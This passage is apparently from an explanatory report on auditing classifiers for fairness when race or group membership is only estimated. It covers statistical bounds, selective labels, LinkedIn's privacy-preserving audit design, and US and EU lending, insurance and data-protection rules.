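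They tried five levels of membership error. Two came from the differences between average probabilities and true group shares in a separate sample of health insurance records, one for BISG and one for a version that adds first names. For the other three, they assumed that the average probability was off by 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the group's share. At the 20 per cent level, a group that made up 10 per cent of the women in a cell could have an average probability of 8 or 12 per cent.

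The size of the membership errors mattered less than how they related to the model's errors. When the two were unrelated, some differences in false positive rates between the groups remained even at high levels of membership error. When they were perfectly correlated, the ranges widened sharply, and at 20 per cent membership error they overlapped for all four groups. At the level of membership error observed for the version with first names, there was little bias in either case.

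Wastvedt and colleagues consider 20 per cent extreme. They also think a correlation is unlikely here, because an unusual name should have little to do with an unusual medical history. Both judgements seem reasonable for osteoporosis but would be harder to defend for a credit model, because names and addresses miss economic differences between neighbours that may also affect the model's errors.

The overlap at the 20 per cent level doesn't show that all four groups could have the same false positive rate. Each woman's probabilities add up to 1, so they can't be too low for every group at once. The auditor would need to calculate the range of each gap directly, using only combinations of errors that can occur together.

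### Choosing among the methods

The methods differ in what they require beyond predictions, true outcomes and membership probabilities.

| Method | Extra data | What the auditor must assume | Gap in the running data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest range (Kallus and colleagues) | None | The probabilities are right among honest customers; a wider version needs them to be right only among all customers | −30 to 30 points |
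| Overlapping data sets (Ramineni and colleagues) | A public table that includes group and shares a variable with the company's records | Both sources describe the same population, or the company's records are right within each value of the shared variable | Selection rates only |
| Labelled subset (Elzayn and colleagues) | Self-reported groups for a random subset | The probabilities are calibrated and the subset gives the right signs | 3.6 to 10 points if both signs are positive |
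| Sensitivity analysis (Wastvedt and colleagues) | The group's share of honest customers | Membership errors stay within the chosen limits | −2.4 to 9.6 points for errors of up to 10 points |

An auditor can also combine a lower bound with an upper bound. Suppose a small labelled subset clearly shows that blue customers fare worse than their green neighbours, but is too small to settle the comparison within groups. The gap is then at least 3.6 points. If the auditor can also defend the claim that at most 66 per cent of the false positives are blue, the gap is at most 9.6 points.

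## What limits the audit besides uncertain group membership

All the estimates for the card issuer assume that an investigation correctly identified the honest accounts and that the auditor knows the result for every customer. If either assumption is false, an audit can be badly wrong even with perfect group labels.

### Errors in the ground truth

Suppose the investigators tend to trust the classifier. It flagged 27 honest blue customers among the original 300, and the investigators wrongly record 9 of them as fraudsters. The records then show 91 honest blue customers, 18 of them flagged, so the blue false positive rate appears to be 19.8 per cent instead of 27. The green rate is still 13 per cent, so the measured gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6.8.

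In this example, investigators' mistakes distort the measured gap less when they are unrelated to the flags. If the investigators got a random 10 per cent of all accounts wrong, the measured rates would be 29.8 and 16.0 per cent. Both would be too high, because some of the customers recorded as honest would be fraudsters whom the classifier rightly flagged. But the gap would be 13.8 points, which is almost right.

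Many records of outcomes depend on whether anyone checked for the outcome. In the osteoporosis audit, Wastvedt and colleagues used a diagnosis within six months of a fracture as the ground truth, so a woman who has the disease but never gets a scan counts as healthy. If one group has less access to scans, more of the model's correct positive predictions for that group will count as false positives.

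An auditor can measure such errors by having investigators re-examine a random sample of cases without being told what the classifier predicted. This works for disputed card payments but less well for reoffending, where the available records usually show arrests rather than crimes.

### Outcomes known only for selected people

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, because the decision under audit determines which ones anyone can see.

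The card issuer would have this problem if it investigated only flagged accounts. The classifier would then have flagged every customer known to be honest, 27 out of 27 for blue and 13 out of 13 for green, so both measured false positive rates would be 100 per cent and the gap between them would be zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove the equivalent result for lending. Among approved applicants, the gap in true positive rates (the share of creditworthy people whom the lender approves) is always zero, however unfair the lender is. This problem does not affect the selection rate or the positive predictive value, because neither requires the outcomes of people the classifier did not select.

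A simple fix is to count every unflagged account as honest. For the original 300 customers, this gives false positive rates of 24.5 and 11.3 per cent, a gap of 13.2 points, which is close to the true 14. But it also counts all the missed fraud as honest, so both false negative rates fall to zero, which hides a real 10-point gap between the groups.

Another option is to train a model on the known outcomes and use it to predict the missing ones. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in these predictions carry over into the audit. For a true positive rate, their formula amounts to

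$$\text{measured rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{people who would repay}}{\text{people counted as repaying}}$$

A lender might receive applications from two groups, each with 600 applicants who would repay. It approves 450 of them in the first group and 300 in the second, so the true approval rates are 75 and 50 per cent. The prediction model is accurate for the first group, but in the second it identifies only 100 of the 300 creditworthy people whom the lender rejected. The auditor counts 400 creditworthy applicants in the second group instead of 600, and calculates an approval rate of 300/400, or 75 per cent. The audit shows no gap, instead of the true 25 points, because the prediction model underrates the same people the lender does.

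The auditor can't check the model's predictions for rejected applicants directly. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate its errors from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. If a lender approved 10 of 100 applicants with short credit histories, each of the 10 would also represent nine rejected ones. This works only if the lender approved at least some applicants of every kind. To make that more likely, Valdrighi and colleagues pool data from all the decision rules the lender has used so far, and their algorithm also favors approving some applicants the lender is unsure about. In partly simulated tests, the resulting decisions were about as fair as those of an algorithm given every applicant's outcome.

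Their method assumes that decisions depend only on recorded characteristics. If loan officers also relied on their impressions of applicants, approved applicants would be a poor guide to rejected applicants with similar records. The method also assumes that everyone's group is known. An auditor who has only membership probabilities would need to use them to estimate the prediction errors for each group, and errors in the predictions and in the membership probabilities could reinforce each other.

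### Who is in the sample

LinkedIn has two sets of figures for the share of its US members in senior roles. One comes from a random sample of members, weighted by their probability of belonging to each demographic group. The other comes from members who answered its voluntary survey on race and ethnicity.

| Source | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, weighted | 23.3% | 21.9% | 1.4 points |
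| Survey respondents | 34.6% | 33.4% | 1.2 points |

Weighting can hardly explain why the survey figures are 11 points higher, because it can shift senior members from one group's estimate to another's but can't change the overall share. More likely, people in senior roles are keener to answer the survey. This seems to have raised the figures for both groups by a similar amount, leaving the gaps nearly the same, but an auditor can't count on that happening. Badrinarayanan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because they describe different populations.

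Reweighting can correct the sample if the auditor knows what affected whether people responded. In the earlier survey example, honest blue customers were half as likely to respond if the classifier had flagged them (3 per cent against 6), which lowered the estimated blue rate from 27 to 16 per cent. The issuer knows whom the classifier flagged, so it can see that flagged customers respond less. If green customers behave the same way, counting every flagged respondent twice returns the blue estimate to exactly 27 per cent.

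If being flagged makes only blue customers less likely to respond, the correction mostly fails. Without group labels for the people who did not respond, the issuer knows only the combined response rate among flagged customers, which is about 4 per cent. Reweighting by that figure gives estimates of 21.8 per cent for blue and 18.4 per cent for green, a gap of 3.4 points compared with the true gap of 14.

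The issuer's data also leave out everyone it turned down for a card. An audit of its customers therefore provides little evidence of how the classifier would treat those people if the issuer relaxed its standards.

### Labels missing more often in some groups

When an auditor uses self-reports for some people and membership probabilities for the rest, the probabilities have to be right for the people who did not answer.

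Of the 1,000 honest Northside customers, 800 are blue. If 20 per cent of the blue customers and 40 per cent of the green ones state their group, 160 blue and 80 green customers drop out of the unlabelled set. This raises the blue share of the remaining 760 from 80 to 84 per cent. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the 160 known blue customers from the expected 800, which leaves 640 blue customers among the 760.

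This mistake matters little when response depends only on group. If the same response rates applied in Southside and the true false positive rates were 20 and 10 per cent everywhere, the combined estimate of the gap would be 5.5 points without the correction and 5.6 with it. Both are well short of the true 10 points because of the weighted estimator's usual bias. The mistake matters much more when response also depends on whether the classifier was wrong, as in the survey example.

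Tomar tested how missing group labels affect an audit's choice of remedy. The experiments used four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, such as predicting income or employment. In each run, an automated audit compared an ordinary model with four methods of making it fairer and recommended one of the five. Tomar then hid some or all of the group labels. In some runs the labels were hidden at random, while in others people in one large group were four times as likely as everyone else to keep theirs.

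Hiding labels changed the audit's recommendation in 37 per cent of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it 54 per cent of the time. Only runs with no labels exceeded that figure, at 60 per cent, and this was an artefact. Without labels, two of the fairness methods produce exactly the same model as using no method, but switches between these identical models were counted as changes of recommendation. Treating identical models as the same recommendation lowered the figure to 44 per cent.

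Tomar's experiments don't show how far missing labels distort a measured gap, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that adjust the model and used the complete set to measure the gaps. Missing labels remain a concern, since missing and mismatched labels affected every outcome in the health records that Ouyang and colleagues studied. The comparison with reruns is also somewhat lenient, because each new seed changed the sample of people as well as the random steps in the software.

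Tomar concludes that a published figure means little without the context needed to interpret it, and proposes that every audit disclose nine things:

| Question | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every method considered; the rule for choosing among them; which methods gave identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often a rerun changes the result; how many labels were available; whether some groups lacked labels more often |
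| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of race and sex; accuracy for the worst-off group; which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns |

Most of this requires only rerunning the software. The list has no entry for how the auditor estimated missing labels, so an audit that uses membership probabilities should also report where those probabilities came from and how well calibrated they are. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other readers of audits.

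### Privacy protection that blurs the groups

LinkedIn's auditing system keeps membership probabilities away from the people who run its products, and keeps the products' results away from the people who hold the probabilities. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe how two teams calculate a weighted total without showing each other their data:

1. The responsible-AI team holds the membership probabilities, and a product team holds the results, such as which members suffered a false positive. Both encrypt their data.
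2. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, and then both sets of IDs get the other team's key as well. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member has the same doubly encrypted ID in both data sets, and the responsible-AI team can match the rows without knowing whose they are.
3. That team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability and adds up the products for each group. The encryption scheme allows additions and multiplications by known numbers without decrypting anything.
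4. The product team decrypts only the six group totals.

This works because the weighted estimator is linear in the results. Its numerator multiplies each result by a known weight and adds the products, and the scheme supports only those two operations. The encryption itself doesn't distort the estimate, and the system can match two data sets of 20 million members in under an hour.

Two other safeguards limit the audit. LinkedIn randomly changes 5.26 per cent of survey answers to a different group, so no one can be sure that a particular answer is genuine. It also lowers any probability above 0.825 to somewhere below that level and spreads the difference over the other groups. Survey answers would otherwise stand out, since they are the only entries with a probability of 1.

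Both safeguards tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose 1,000 blue and 1,000 green people have all stated their group truthfully, and their false positive rates are 20 and 10 per cent. Swapping 5.26 per cent of the labels moves about 53 people from each group into the other. The measured rates become about 19.5 and 10.5 per cent, and the gap falls from 10 points to 8.9. Capping every probability at 0.825 makes each person count as at least 17.5 per cent a member of the other group, which reduces the gap further, to about 5.8 points.

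The effect on LinkedIn's real audits should be smaller, because only about 6 per cent of members have answered the survey and only about a tenth of BISG estimates exceed the cap. But the survey labels are less reliable for small groups. With six groups, each answer has about a 1 per cent chance of being changed to any particular wrong one. If 1,000 of 100,000 respondents belong to a group, about 947 of them keep their label and about 1,042 people from other groups acquire it, so more than half of the people with that label belong to other groups.

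LinkedIn knows exactly how often it changes answers, so it could calculate the original rates. In the two-group example, dividing the gap of 8.9 points by 0.895 recovers the original 10. The correction would also magnify chance variation. Badrinarayanan and colleagues leave this correction to future work, and they do not mention plans to correct for the cap.

Meta's similar system for measuring fairness in its advertising adds random noise to the final totals instead of to each person's data. This noise makes a measured gap less certain without shrinking it towards zero. However, it protects privacy less, because the system handles people's real answers until the last step.

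### Differences within a category

BISG uses six broad groups because US federal statistics do. Badrinarayanan and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that these categories can hide groups with distinct problems, but take no position on it.

If a classifier has a false positive rate of 6 per cent for one Asian community and 24 per cent for another of the same size, the rate for Asian people as a whole is 15 per cent. If the White rate is also 15 per cent, an auditor will report no gap. Finer categories would reveal the difference, but the census surname table doesn't have them, and smaller groups have larger margins of error. The auditor would have to ask people or build name lists for each community, as Chasalow and colleagues did for religious sects in Lebanon.

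Splitting by sex is easier when the records include it, because the auditor can apply the weighted estimator to women and men separately. But surnames are a poorer guide to race for women who have taken a husband's name. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. The city's rules let employers leave out any category with less than 2 per cent of the people in the data, so the published results may omit the groups that are hardest to measure.

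Even a complete breakdown may not reliably identify which group is worst off. Tomar applied a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group. In cases where some combination of race and sex ended up worse off, the group with the lowest accuracy changed 73 per cent of the time. Just rerunning the original model changed it 58 per cent of the time.

### What a gap leaves open

The same gap can have different causes. The hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and no one in a low-income one has a 40-point gap between its two groups, although it never considers race. A lender that ignored income and approved 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would have the same gap. The second lender discriminates directly. Whether the first is doing anything wrong depends on whether income is a fair basis for the decision and whether a less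 harmful criterion would work as well.

Closing a gap may not help anyone. In Tomar's experiments, separate thresholds cut the largest error-rate gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but they also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group. On a measure that gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Philosophers call this levelling down, and an audit that reported only the gap would show it as an improvement.

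Tomar's automated audit would have rejected nearly all of these results, because it ruled out any remedy that lowered accuracy by more than one point. Separate thresholds would also be hard to apply when group membership is estimated. The lender would have to use each applicant's membership probability to make the decision, and Chen and colleagues note that US lenders are not allowed to use estimated race this way.

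### The dispute over inferring race

Some people object to estimating anyone's race. Someone who leaves a question about race blank may have done so deliberately, and an estimate based on their surname and address gets around that choice. The estimate may also be wrong, and storing it creates a risk that it could leak or help someone discriminate.

LinkedIn's engineers took such objections seriously. They refused to assign members to a group. They also abandoned an early design that would have stored the randomly altered survey answers, because it would have attached false labels to real people. The system they built recalculates the probabilities for each audit and then deletes them, and members can opt out.

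The main argument for estimating group membership is that there is often no other way to audit. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points out that the rules meant to prevent discrimination also restrict collection of the data needed to detect it. A 2023 British government report called the lack of demographic data a major barrier to finding bias in AI systems and considered proxies as one possible solution. Even if auditors don't estimate race, the classifier may still be picking up the same information from people's addresses.

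The objections seem much stronger against a stored label than against a weight that exists only while software computes a total. But deleting the weights afterwards does not resolve the issue of consent. An opt-out system will include many people who have never heard of it, and those who do opt out may differ from those who stay, which would make the sample less representative.

A trusted third party could avoid some of this conflict by holding people's self-reported data, linking the data to a company's results and returning only the figures for each group. Airbnb has used an outside partner to compare how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races, although the partner estimated race instead of asking. A third party can improve privacy, but somebody still has to collect the answers, and reluctant people may be no more willing to give them to a third party.

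### Lending law in the United States

The car-loan case against Ally in 2013 was the first of several in which US authorities relied on estimated race. Chen and colleagues describe the $98 million Ally paid as a fine, but $80 million of it was compensation for borrowers. By 2016, authorities had brought related cases against Fifth Third Bank and the lending arms of Honda and Toyota.

Critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties of this size. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science" in a 2015 report. A 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, and later academic work found the same. In the mortgage test described earlier, this happened when each borrower was assigned to a single group, but not when borrowers were weighted by their group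 probabilities. The evidence therefore does not show that estimated race exaggerates discrimination in general. Nobody could check the Ally figure against recorded race, because car lenders do not collect it.

Compensation is also difficult. An auditor can estimate a gap without deciding who belongs to which group, but a regulator has to decide whether to send a cheque to each person, including a borrower with a 0.5 probability of being Black.

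Gaps in error rates between groups matter most under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a lender liable for a policy that disproportionately harms one group, even if the lender did not intend it. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21. The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as written, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

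Under the new rule, a measured gap is no longer enough to begin a disparate-impact claim under the Act. The Act still forbids intentional discrimination, but a gap is only indirect evidence of intent.

Courts may still reverse the change. The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to the Law360 headline *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

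### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The 2023 draft of its testing rule was unusually specific. Life insurers would have run regressions on assigned race, holding constant the type and size of the policy and the applicant's age, sex and tobacco use. A gap that was statistically significant and above a set size would have triggered a search for the data responsible.

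Life insurers objected that this was too rigid. In June 2024 their trade association proposed an alternative that would also control for the output of the insurer's own model. If a model gives Black applicants worse scores and the insurer sets premiums strictly by score, applicants with the same score pay the same premium. That version of the test would therefore find no gap, even if the scores themselves were unfair.

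Colorado has still not adopted a testing rule. It has extended its broader requirements from life insurers to car and health insurers, effective October 15, 2025, as InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires these companies to correct any unfair racial discrimination they detect through tests the regulator establishes. Because these tests do not yet exist, the regulator has excused insurers from describing their testing in their annual reports, and it renewed that exemption on June 10, 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

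In a circular letter of July 2024, New York's financial regulator encouraged insurers to check whether their pricing and underwriting affect protected groups disproportionately. The regulator does not expect insurers to collect more demographic data for this purpose, and it allows them to infer group membership by "accepted statistical methodologies". It does not specify which methods qualify, so an insurer could weight people by their probability of belonging to each group or assign each person to a single group.

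### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the EU, estimating ethnic origin from names may not avoid the legal restrictions on sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the data protection regulation also covers information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. A membership probability could well count as such information.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for audits that allows the provider of a high-risk system to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.
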